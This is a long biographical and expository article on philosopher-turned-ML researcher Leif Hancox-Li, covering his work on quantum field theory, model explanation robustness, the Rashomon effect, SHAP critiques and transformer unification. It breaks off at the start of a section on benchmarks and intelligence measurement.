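# Leif Hancox-Li: from philosophy of science to machine learning research in industry

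## Career: philosophy of science, Capital One and Vijil

Leif Hancox-Li trained as a philosopher of science and became a machine learning researcher, first at the US bank Capital One and later at Vijil, a company that tests and monitors AI systems for other businesses. Since 2020 Hancox-Li has published papers, mostly with co-authors, on what makes an explanation of a model good and what benchmarks measure (a benchmark is one or more datasets with a metric for comparing models). The later papers discuss the values that people build into definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks.

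Machine learning models find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. Many of the most accurate models combine their inputs in such complicated ways that even their builders can't tell by inspecting them why a given input led to a given output. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining models, and they argue over which is best mostly in technical terms. Hancox-Li thinks they disagree partly because people want different things from an explanation or a test, and no proof can settle which they should want. A 2021 paper applying this idea to a popular family of explanation methods won a best paper award at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Hancox-Li has also served on the conference's program committee several times and as an area chair for its 2024 meeting.

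### Philosophy of physics

Hancox-Li earned a physics degree at the University of Chicago, and while there wrote programs to estimate the probability of a rare particle decay from experimental data. From 2007 to 2009, Hancox-Li worked at the Bioinformatics Institute in Singapore on a machine learning program that tracked breast cancer cells in videos. Hancox-Li then did a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh from 2009 to 2015, writing a dissertation on mathematical modeling techniques in quantum field theory.

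Quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics, comes in more than one version. Working physicists start from a Lagrangian, a formula that specifies the fields and how they interact, and calculate predictions from it by successive approximation. The predictions agree with experiment extremely well, but the approximations don't by themselves show that there is an exact theory for them to approximate. Axiomatic field theorists instead write down general conditions that any quantum field theory ought to meet (for instance, that measurements can't disturb each other if they are too far apart for light to pass between them) and prove what follows. Their work is rigorous, but the axioms don't determine which particles and forces exist.

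Constructive field theory tries to join the two. A constructive theorist takes a particular Lagrangian and tries to prove that some well-defined mathematical object, called a solution, both satisfies the axioms and corresponds to that Lagrangian. The solution must also be "nontrivial", which rules out the easy case where the fields never interact.

In *Solutions in Constructive Field Theory*, which PhilArchive, an index of philosophy papers, dates to 2017, Hancox-Li asked how these solutions relate to the other two versions of the theory. He gives the physicists' version more credit than a purist about rigor would, because its Lagrangian sets the conditions for success and supplies information that guides the search for solutions. An object could satisfy every axiom and still have nothing to do with the forces the theorist set out to describe. Solutions matter to philosophers because they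 describe how the theory's systems behave, and so what the theory implies about the world. Similarly, someone has to solve the equations of Newton's law of gravity to learn what orbits it allows. The paper bears on a dispute among philosophers over whether to interpret the rigorous version of the theory or the one physicists use.

Hancox-Li (2014), in *Coarse-Graining as a Route to Microscopic Physics*, had already defended a related point about the renormalization group, a set of techniques for tracking how a theory changes as one blurs out its fine detail. Hancox-Li concluded that these techniques shed light on the microscopic dynamics, which the axioms alone don't automatically give. The opposing view was that the techniques only take us from the microscopic theory, which the axioms supply, to predictions at larger scales. But constructive theorists use them in the other direction, starting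 with a version of the theory that has a smallest permitted distance and showing that a definite theory remains as that distance shrinks to zero. Critics can't dismiss this work as loose physicists' mathematics, because the constructive versions of the techniques are rigorous.

Neither paper mentions machine learning in its abstract, and the connection is easy to overstate. But the 2017 question of where the standard of success for a formal construction comes from closely resembles one in a 2021 discussion of explanation methods that researchers derive from axioms.

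### Capital One

Hancox-Li moved into industry through technical writing. After a postdoctoral position at the University of Southern California that included designing writing courses, Hancox-Li wrote documentation at the software company Laserfiche from 2017 to 2019. In 2019 Hancox-Li joined Capital One as a senior technical writer, documenting a machine learning platform and writing guidance on responsible AI for the bank's data scientists. A first paper on explaining models, *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li 2020), was posted in December 2019, before Hancox-Li became a senior data scientist in 2020. PhilSci Archive lists it under the same author entry as the 2017 physics paper, which confirms that the same person wrote both.

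As a data scientist, Hancox-Li implemented explanation tools for black-box models, ran user studies inside the company and led evaluation work on large language models. The tools included SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input a number for its influence on the output. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) criticized the hope of SHAP's creators that its principles would hold for explanation in general.

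Unlike most companies, a bank has a legal reason to care about explaining its decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. "Your score was too low" is not specific enough under the regulation that implements the act. A lender that uses a points table can look up where the applicant lost the most points. A model that combines hundreds of inputs, each of which matters more or less depending on the others, has no such table, so the lender needs a method for deciding which inputs count as the reasons. Different methods can pick out different inputs.

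Lo, Mishra and colleagues (2023) built models to forecast the risk on home equity credit from a real dataset, then worked out what loan companies, regulators, applicants and data scientists each needed to have explained. They modified existing tools to produce better explanations for different groups, which suggests that no off-the-shelf method served everybody.

Capital One was discussing explainability publicly before Hancox-Li arrived. In *5 Qs for Adam Wenchel*, New (2017) asked Wenchel, the vice president who headed the bank's Center for Machine Learning, why the subject interested the bank so much. Wenchel began with its push into deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks that are especially hard to interpret. For a 2019 conference talk, O'Reilly's *Executive Briefing*, the bank's speakers described their problem as trying new types of model while keeping the rigor that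 regulators expect. In *An integral, pragmatic approach to explainable AI*, Capital One says it aims to build explainability into every stage of a model's life, from data collection to monitoring, and admits that it doesn't "have all the answers yet". Capital One's *Machine learning's impact on finance*, a research summary updated in March 2024, lists explainable AI alongside language processing and privacy-preserving methods. These are the company's descriptions of its own aims, so they show that the bank was interested in explainability but reveal little about how it explains any given credit decision.

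### Vijil

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), presented in June 2023, still listed Hancox-Li at Capital One. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024), from October 2024, listed Vijil. The move probably came late in this period, since Hancox-Li was still at Capital One while serving as an area chair for FAccT 2024. Neither paper gives a job title.

Former senior staff of Amazon's cloud business founded Vijil in 2023. The company launched publicly in July 2024 with Vijil Evaluate, a product that tests chatbots and similar systems for performance, reliability, security and safety, using a collection of more than 200,000 prompts. It is meant for companies in regulated industries that have working prototypes but are afraid to release them. In its launch announcement, Vijil harshly criticized existing benchmarks, arguing that most academic ones are irrelevant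 to business use, that public test questions leak into training data, and that a single run can take days and cost thousands of dollars.

By 2026 Vijil's business had shifted toward AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Vijil described a platform with one module that turns a company's policies into tests, a second that enforces those policies while an agent runs, and a third that proposes improvements based on what happens in use. In April 2026 Vijil hired the machine learning researcher Tim G. J. Rudner as chief scientist, to direct a research team working on how agents fail and how to oversee them. Vijil named no other member of the team in the announcement, so it is undocumented what Hancox-Li's role at the company was and whether Hancox-Li still worked there in 2026.

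When Vijil launched, it listed "ethical behavior" among the things to test. Three months later, Hancox-Li and a co-author published a critique of what is probably the most-cited dataset for testing ethics in language models. Neither the company nor the paper connects the two, though the timing suggests a link. The shared subject is not evidence of how Vijil's tests work.

### Co-authors and public appearances

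Hancox-Li wrote the 2021 paper with I. Elizabeth Kumar, then at the University of Utah, and a 2022 paper on the field's convergence on a few model designs with Nic Fishman, then at Oxford. His longest collaboration is with Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, on benchmarks and AGI. Andrew Smart of Google Research joined them for *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li marked themselves as equal contributors on each of their papers from 2023 and 2024, so there is no good way to credit an idea in those papers to only one of them.

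Hancox-Li's talks are less well documented than the papers. Joint work with Blili-Hamelin was on the program of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in late 2022, and the two were on the 2024 program with the paper on testing ethics. The 2022 work also prompted a podcast episode from the AI auditing firm BABL AI. Brown (2023), in *AI and Research Ethics*, introduced it as a conversation about putting AI ethics into practice in industry and research. Blili-Hamelin was the guest, and the notes list Hancox-Li as co-author.

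### Epistemic values, ethical values and "value-laden"

Nearly all of the machine learning papers depend on a concept from the philosophy of science, epistemic values, which are standards for judging knowledge such as accuracy, simplicity or generality. These values can conflict. A model with three inputs may be easier to understand but somewhat less accurate than one with three hundred, and someone who prefers the smaller model is ranking simplicity above accuracy. Hancox-Li and Kumar treat predictive accuracy as one epistemic value among others. It is reasonable to want, but it became the dominant standard for measuring the importance of inputs partly through historical accident, and the field could have put more weight on describing the process that produced the data.

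Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li define ethical values broadly, as considerations about which actions are more worth pursuing or which outcomes are more worth bringing about, and they include social and political aims. They call a choice value-laden when it depends on ethical values, and the interesting cases are choices that look purely technical.

A lending model gives a simple example. It estimates each applicant's chance of default, and someone has to set the cutoff above which the bank refuses the loan. A low cutoff turns away many people who would have repaid, while a high one lets through more loans that go bad, which hurts the bank and often the borrower. Data on defaults can't determine the cutoff until someone decides how bad each kind of mistake is. Philosophers make this point more generally in what they call the argument from inductive risk. They argue that when errors have serious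 social consequences, ethical values should influence how much evidence we require before accepting a claim.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey responded to this in the 1950s by arguing that the scientist can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. In the lending case, this works fairly well for the cutoff. It works less well for earlier decisions, because the person who builds the model has already chosen which past loans to learn from, what counts as a default and when the model is good enough to use, and the probability reflects those choices.

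"Value-laden" covers claims of different strength. Almost everyone accepts that values help decide which questions researchers study. The claim that values should also help set the standards for accepting an answer is more controversial. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li defend both claims, though they follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in keeping a place for a limited form of value neutrality. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe value-laden assumptions as choices on which people can legitimately disagree, not as flaws, and they object to definitions of AGI that leave those choices unstated.

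In practice the two kinds of value are often hard to separate. An applicant who is refused credit and asks for an explanation wants to know how the model reached its answer, but may also want grounds for challenging the lender. Hancox-Li and Kumar observe that requests for explanations of algorithms are often part of an ethical demand for accountability, and that a method which helps a data scientist debug a model may be useless to the applicant.

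## What makes an explanation of a model good: the papers of 2020 and 2021

In the 2020 paper on robustness, Hancox-Li listed four things that an explanation of a model can be about. For a lending model they would be:

1. How the model treats cases close to a particular one, such as applicants who closely resemble the one it rejected.
2. How the model turns inputs into outputs in general, for all applicants.
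3. What would have to change for one case to come out differently. For instance, the model would have approved this applicant with $5,000 less debt.
4. How the model captures real patterns, such as a tendency of people who repaid past loans to repay the next one.

Hancox-Li thinks researchers disagree about which explanations are good partly because they seldom say whether they hope to learn about the world from a model or only about the model itself.

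The paper's main claim is that an explanation should be robust if we want it to reveal real patterns, but needn't be if we only want to know how one model computes its outputs. An explanation is robust when several methods or models that are at least partly independent lead to it. A real pattern in this sense doesn't have to be causal. Two features might interact in every good model because some third thing affects both, and that would still give a scientist something to investigate.

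### Why agreement might be evidence

Philosophers often trace the idea that robustness indicates reality to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote about it in 1966. Every model rests on assumptions that may be false. If models with different assumptions give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one assumption.

Another argument uses probability. If three independent methods are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A single method with three steps that each fail 20% of the time goes wrong if any step does, so its chance of failure is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If the three methods answer a yes-or-no question and all agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.5% (0.008 divided by 0.52, the chance that they agree).

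These numbers are small only because the methods' errors are assumed to be independent. If half of each method's errors instead come from a flaw in their shared data, that flaw makes all three wrong together with probability 0.1. The chance that all three are wrong, for any reason, is then about 0.101, more than twelve times higher.

Models trained on the same data are in roughly this position. Hancox-Li acknowledged in a footnote that independence is complicated, and left to future work the question of whether equally good models count as even partly independent. A decision tree and a linear model make different assumptions, so a result they agree on probably isn't an artifact of either. But if police record crimes more completely in some neighborhoods than in others, both models will learn the same distorted pattern. Their agreement is good evidence about the data but much weaker evidence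 about the world, and the paper tends not to distinguish the two. Some philosophers doubt that agreement among purely theoretical models is evidence at all. Hancox-Li replied, correctly, that machine learning models are at least built on observations, but the models being compared often share the same observations.

### Unstable explanations and the Rashomon effect

Part of the paper's evidence concerns methods that explain one decision at a time. The popular method LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behavior near a single case to show which inputs matter there. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested whether LIME and SHAP give similar explanations for similar cases. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on standard datasets. For each case in a random sample, they searched nearby for the case whose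 explanation differed most relative to its distance. Some nearly identical cases got considerably different explanations. They also altered a photograph too slightly for most people to notice. The image classifier still labeled it a bull mastiff, with a confidence of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but a method that highlights influential pixels produced a very different picture.

These are worst cases that the researchers searched for, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would meet one. They also concern a different property from the one Hancox-Li defined, since a method could be perfectly stable under small changes and still disagree with every other method. Measurement error connects the two properties. Nobody records an applicant's income exactly, and an explanation that flips within the margin of error is poor evidence about the role of income.

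Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that stability matters less for someone who is only debugging a model. Hancox-Li partly disagreed, because data scientists also use explanations to decide which data to collect and how to build the next version, and those decisions require patterns that persist.

The paper's other main evidence is the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many models predict about equally well but suggest different explanations. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, measured it on data about 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica had used the same data to investigate COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dong and Rudin predicted reoffending within two years from six features, including age, race and prior criminal history. To measure a feature's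 importance, they scrambled its values across defendants and divided the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature.

Among the good logistic regression models, the importance of prior history ranged from 1 to about 1.13 and that of race from 1 to about 1.05, where 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable at all. Models that relied less on prior history tended to rely more on race, and decision trees showed a similar pattern. Dong and Rudin had described how this could happen. If race has no effect on reoffending but courts convict Black defendants more readily, then race and criminal record carry overlapping information, and a model can rely more on one and less on the other. In Hancox-Li's view, someone who picks a model that doesn't rely on race and says that race is unimportant is correct about that model but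 wrong about the data.

The effect also occurs on other datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout to explain different kinds of model whose predictions agreed, and the explanations still differed on which features mattered. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), such differences aren't conclusive evidence that the models work by different mechanisms.

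### Choosing the most acceptable explanation

If many models predict equally well, an organization can choose the one whose explanation people will like best. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard. A lender could pick the model in which race and gender look unimportant and never mention the others.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed how well a selective explanation can work. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender and to include past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each explanation matched the model's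 predictions at least 97% of the time.

Only 9.1% of those who saw the actual rules trusted the model, as did only 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender along with the two facts they wanted it to use. When the explanation left out race, gender and both of those facts, 70% trusted the model. When it mentioned only the facts they wanted, 88% did. Each figure comes from about ten people, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Explanations can mislead in this way because other facts can stand in for race, so an explanation can match a model's predictions without naming what the model uses.

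The experiment supports only part of Hancox-Li's argument. The students saw misleading explanations of a model that did use race. A lender that switches to a model without race and describes it truthfully has changed how it makes decisions, which is much better. Hancox-Li replies that a combination of other inputs may still act as a proxy for race, and that most applicants, unlike a data scientist, wouldn't realize this. People also tend to take the explanation of a refusal as a justification for it. If a hundred other explanations would have been just as good, an applicant who heard only one could fairly feel that the lender had withheld something.

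Cynthia Rudin, Dong's co-author, sees the multiplicity of models as an advantage. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that if the data permit a large set of accurate models, the set often contains one that people can understand directly, without a separate method to explain a black box. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes this to noise. Where outcomes are partly random, as in credit and crime, added complexity improves accuracy very little. Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac and found that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin doesn't extend the argument to images and language, where the right answer is rarely random.

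Rudin's group also has a partial answer to the moral hazard. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that one can check a company's claim that no fairer model was available by searching the set of good models for the fairest. The check helps only if an outsider has the data and a reason to look. It also depends on the type of model. Researchers can list all the good small decision trees for a dataset, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a full listing as intractable in general. Hancox-Li accepts that having a choice of models is useful when a trustworthy expert does the choosing. The two sides disagree about what happens when the organization choosing would rather avoid embarrassment, and there Hancox-Li's worry seems right.

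Hancox-Li mostly considered models that reach the same decision for different reasons. Applicants have a stronger complaint when one model would refuse them a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes corrections that reduce such disagreement but lose some accuracy.

### Feminist epistemology and universal standards

In 2021 Hancox-Li and Kumar examined feature importance methods, which include SHAP. Researchers who introduce such methods often call certain mathematical properties desirable without saying for whom or for what. Hancox-Li and Kumar use feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how gender and social position affect what people know and whose knowledge counts, to criticize this habit.

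They rely on two ideas from feminist epistemology. Situated knowledge, which they take from Donna Haraway, means that everyone knows things from some social position, though some accounts can still be less false than others. Standpoint theory adds that people with little power can have an advantage in understanding the system they live under. For example, someone repeatedly denied housing by an algorithm may notice failures that its designers never see.

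A good part of the paper's argument would hold without this framework. User studies alone suggest that the best explanation depends on its purpose. In one study, SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, while in another it produced explanations that fit human intuition. The proposal that people affected by algorithms should help design the explanations relies more on standpoint theory. Hancox-Li and Kumar defend it by drawing on the philosophical literature and arguing that machine learning practitioners are unrepresentative. They report no trial of explanations designed this way, and they warn that participation doesn't solve every problem.

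Hancox-Li and Kumar also object to the way explanation methods reach users. SHAP comes as a software package that lets users draw charts with little effort. Programmers normally consider it good design to hide details, but here the details include the choices in dispute. Their paper cites research in which many data scientists trusted charts that they couldn't describe.

### The dispute over SHAP

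SHAP adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

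Shapley's rule is the only one that meets three conditions. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares, players who never contribute get nothing, and shares from two games add up when the games are combined. This uniqueness matters only to someone who wants all three conditions, and game theorists themselves have called the condition about combining games mathematically convenient.

Hancox-Li and Kumar focus on a related requirement, additivity, under which the importances for a case must sum to the gap being divided. This is natural in a linear model with unrelated inputs, but where inputs interact, it forces a division that may mean very little. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs, each averaging zero. If three such inputs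 are 1, 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets an importance of 3.33, even though one is ten times as large as the others.

Additivity also leaves open what to do when inputs are correlated. Take a model that outputs x1, and let x2 be an exact copy of x1. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to explain the case where both are 1. The output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. Before dividing it, we have to decide what to expect when we know only some of the inputs:

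| Known inputs | Expected output, ignoring the correlation | Expected output, respecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we ignore the correlation, learning x1 adds 0.5 in either order and learning x2 adds nothing, so the importances are 0.5 and 0. If we account for it, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. Both answers satisfy additivity. If x2 were an applicant's race and x1 were a neighborhood that tracked it exactly, an audit that ignored the correlation would find that race had no importance, while one that accounted for it would find that race had as much importance as neighborhood.

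Kumar and colleagues argued that both options have serious problems. Ignoring correlations means running the model on impossible inputs, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, and a dishonest designer can exploit this by making a discriminatory model give unbiased outputs for them. Respecting correlations makes the result depend on which inputs one chooses to list. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two independent inputs, A and B, are both 1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each gets an importance of 0.375. Adding an exact copy of B to the list raises A's importance to 0.417, though the model's predictions haven't changed.

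They also doubted that Shapley values help people act. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)² and their x is 1, above the average of 0. SHAP gives x a large positive importance, which may tempt the person to raise x further, even though their score is already at its maximum.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, whose team included SHAP's creators, replied that each option suits a different purpose. For loans, they recommended ignoring correlations, since applicants want to know about the model the bank uses. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and reset each applicant's inputs to the average one by one, following each method's ranking of their importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations. For biology, they recommended respecting correlations. They simulated a drug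 response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that respected correlations recovered more of the 40.

The loan result follows largely from the mathematics, as Chen and colleagues recognized, because resetting an input that the model barely uses can hardly change its output. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that the test is unrealistic, since applicants can rarely change one input without changing others. This is a good criticism of the test, but it doesn't overturn the recommendation, because a lender that must give reasons for a refusal needs to know which inputs its model used, and an explanation that respects correlations can attribute influence to an input the model didn't use. Whether explanations should respect correlations is still controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

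Hancox-Li and Kumar want researchers to test explanations on the people who will use them, working on real problems, instead of relying on universal standards. Many existing studies ask people recruited online to judge explanations without telling them what the predictions are for. Hancox-Li and Kumar also propose displays that discourage overtrust. A chart could show the importances of strongly correlated inputs as uncertain, since separate bars suggest separate effects. An interface could also show several explanations of one model side by side. The two didn't test these designs, and a chart that makes an overconfident data scientist more cautious might leave an applicant with nothing to act on.

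### Convergence and pluralism

The 2020 paper treats differing explanations of a model as a problem, while the 2021 paper argues for allowing more than one. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hancox-Li asked for explanations to agree only where someone wants to learn about the world, and called the search for a single set of standards a fool's errand.

In the SHAP example, a second model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would make the same predictions on real data, so the pair is a small case of the Rashomon effect. If we ignore the correlation, the importances of x1 and x2 switch from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5, but if we account for it, they are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. By the 2020 standard, the values that account for the correlation are the robust ones. But we can't use them to tell which input a given model uses, which is what we want to know for some purposes.

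Disagreement between methods is therefore a warning sign only when they are meant to measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point in general, and adds that the methods in commonly reported disagreements are often meant to measure different things. *XALIGN* (2026), a study of tools for comparing explanations, treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't an artifact of one technique, but not as proof that it is correct or causal.

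Hancox-Li's definition also doesn't specify how similar two explanations must be to count as the same. In the credit risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped people's exact ages into bands. Depending on the setup, the SHAP value for age changed substantially in 45% to 94% of cases without any change in the predicted class, yet the ranking of features barely changed. The explanations in both studies are robust only by a loose standard.

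Where good explanations differ, both papers favor showing people the range. In 2020 Hancox-Li doubted that this would do much for the trust of non-experts, citing Lakkaraju and Bastani as finding that users distrusted a tool for exploring several explanations. That misreads the result. The six law students who hadn't taken part in the main trust test used the tool, and only one of them trusted the discriminatory model. The other five were right to distrust it, and Lakkaraju and Bastani counted the result in favor of interactive explanations. The sample is tiny, but it is some evidence for the kind of display that Hancox-Li and Kumar proposed a year later.

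## Values in model architectures and benchmarks: the papers of 2022 and 2023

In 2020 Hancox-Li recommended checking whether different kinds of model agree, which depends on having different kinds to compare. By 2022 much of machine learning was converging on one kind, the transformer, a neural network design that its inventors built for translation. A transformer takes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and uses a technique called attention to calculate how much each item should affect the interpretation of the others. The same design can process an image as a sequence of patches. Transformers soon led the rankings in image classification, speech recognition and most language tasks.

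In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) asked whether this convergence, which they called unification, is good for knowledge and for society. They left aside the problems of very large models and datasets, which other researchers had already discussed, so their arguments should apply to any single design that takes over the field.

### Reasons for unification

Scientists value unified theories for several reasons, and Fishman and Hancox-Li examine whether each applies to machine learning. One reason is that different phenomena may share an underlying nature. Physicists expect a few laws to cover many phenomena because all matter consists of the same particles. Similarly, some in machine learning hope that artificial networks and brains are the same sort of thing, so that one network design could reproduce human intelligence.

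Fishman and Hancox-Li reject this, mainly because researchers have repeatedly chosen performance over biology. A training method from the 1980s adjusted each connection using only local information, roughly as the cortex does. Researchers dropped it for backpropagation, which needs an error signal from the whole network but trains much faster. Real neurons also transform their inputs before adding them up. Copying this would often take one line of code, but few researchers have done it. Transformers had no biological inspiration, and they displaced image models whose design came from studies of the visual cortex. This history is good evidence about what motivates researchers but weaker evidence about the networks, since engineers who care only about performance could still build something that works like a brain in some respects.

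Unified theories can also explain why separate laws hold, as the kinetic theory of gases did for several gas laws. One might hope that a single architecture's inductive biases would similarly explain why AI succeeds at many tasks. These biases are tendencies to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, and every learning method needs them to generalize. But in 2022 theorists couldn't fully describe the inductive biases of much simpler networks, let alone those of transformers.

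A single architecture could also explain success across tasks if it used the same mechanisms for all of them. Fishman and Hancox-Li borrowed a spectrum from a Stanford report on general-purpose models. At one end, a model reuses a few mechanisms for every task, so understanding how it does one task helps researchers understand the next. At the other end, it is effectively a collection of separate models, and researchers have to work out each task from scratch. Fishman and Hancox-Li thought it was unclear where transformers fell, and called the prospects for explanation mixed.

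Their verdict on simplicity is also mixed. Unification results in fewer models, but each is more complicated than the specialized ones it replaces. Besides, philosophers who favor simple theories usually do so because they think such theories are more likely to be true, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a transformer to be true.

Shared tools are the only reason they accept without much reservation. Vision researchers can now borrow techniques from papers about language, and the two groups can cooperate without agreeing about everything else.

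### Risks

If a model seems to work on anything, a company has less reason to pay for domain experts, who know which data are misleading and when an output is absurd. Fishman and Hancox-Li count as experts the people a system could harm, which extends the 2021 argument for involving those people in designing explanations.

Path dependence is the best supported of the risks Fishman and Hancox-Li describe. It means that earlier choices make later alternatives harder to pursue, whatever their merit. Someone who wants to develop a rival to neural networks has worse software, fewer published results to build on and less practice at making the method work. In vision, transformers beat the older convolutional networks partly because of engineering improvements that had little to do with attention. When researchers added some of these improvements to convolutional networks, they became competitive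 again on large image datasets. So a design can rank higher on a leaderboard because it has been tuned better. This doesn't show that a neglected method could match transformers at language. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that the only way to find out is to invest as much in the alternatives.

Convergence also leaves other sciences with fewer independent methods for checking a result, which is a loss according to the 2020 argument for robustness. And groups of varied models can outperform groups of similar models that are individually better, though the authors concede that experts can beat a diverse group of non-experts.

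Unified models are harder to understand, too. They lack the hand-built inputs that people could interpret, and they combine text and images in ways nobody fully understands. This is also an ethical problem in decisions such as lending.

Finally, Fishman and Hancox-Li worry about power. Whoever controls a general-purpose model influences many areas of life, and one model's arbitrary mistake could keep the same person from getting a loan, a job and an apartment. These worries are reasonable, but they are about many organizations sharing one model, while most of the paper is about many models sharing one architecture. Two lenders can train transformers on different data and reach different decisions. Open release of unified models might reduce the concentration of power and let outsiders audit them, which Fishman and Hancox-Li list as a possible benefit, but a flaw in a shared model would then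 spread wherever the model is used.

### Do general models share mechanisms?

Two of the paper's philosophical points don't depend on the evidence available in 2022: a shared architecture doesn't guarantee shared mechanisms, and an architecture that beats neglected alternatives hasn't been fairly compared with them. Its judgments about how transformers work internally were provisional, and researchers have since tested them.

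In most of this work, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a model that do a particular task. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if they replaced a part's activity with its activity on a different input, then keep the parts with the largest effect.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models the same five tasks in text and in images, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. The text and image circuits for each task shared only 18% of their components on average. But performance barely fell when the researchers swapped the parts that handle the question or produce the answer between the two circuits, so different components were doing interchangeable work. Only the parts that process the list or picture itself weren't interchangeable. The 2022 spectrum doesn't distinguish between sharing components and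 sharing a function.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found that the circuits a model uses depend on the ability a task requires. Five language models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", different ones to spell out the same expression without calculating it, and largely separate ones for grammar. Similarly, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two ways of prompting a model for the same task shared 73% of the relevant attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the sequence. Unrelated tasks often relied on different heads. But even one task can involve several mechanisms, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). *Weight Patching* (2026) found that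 Llama models follow instructions using a common overall process but mostly different components for each kind of instruction.

These results put transformers somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, if circuits are a reliable guide. Li and Subramani (2026) give reasons to doubt that they are in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. With one standard method and circuits made of large components, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but inconsistent across examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

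They also compared two methods for finding circuits. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the two methods' large-component circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while one method's circuits for *different* tasks scored 0.56. By Hancox-Li's 2020 standard, these explanations aren't robust, and whether a transformer looks like one model or many depends partly on the method and the size of the components.

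Researchers have made more progress on measuring inductive biases than on explaining them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict them accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should have generalized easily. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed from sample to sample. This transformer was trained only on orbital data, so we can't assume the same of models with broader training. Still, the experiment supports the philosophical point well, since one model made good predictions in many cases without one law underlying them all.

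### Thick concepts and the measurement of intelligence

What leaderboards measure matters if they help decide which designs get investment. *Making Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, compares machine learning benchmarks with IQ tests because both score performance on a chosen set of tasks and rank the people or systems tested. The comparison is not about whether machines think like people.

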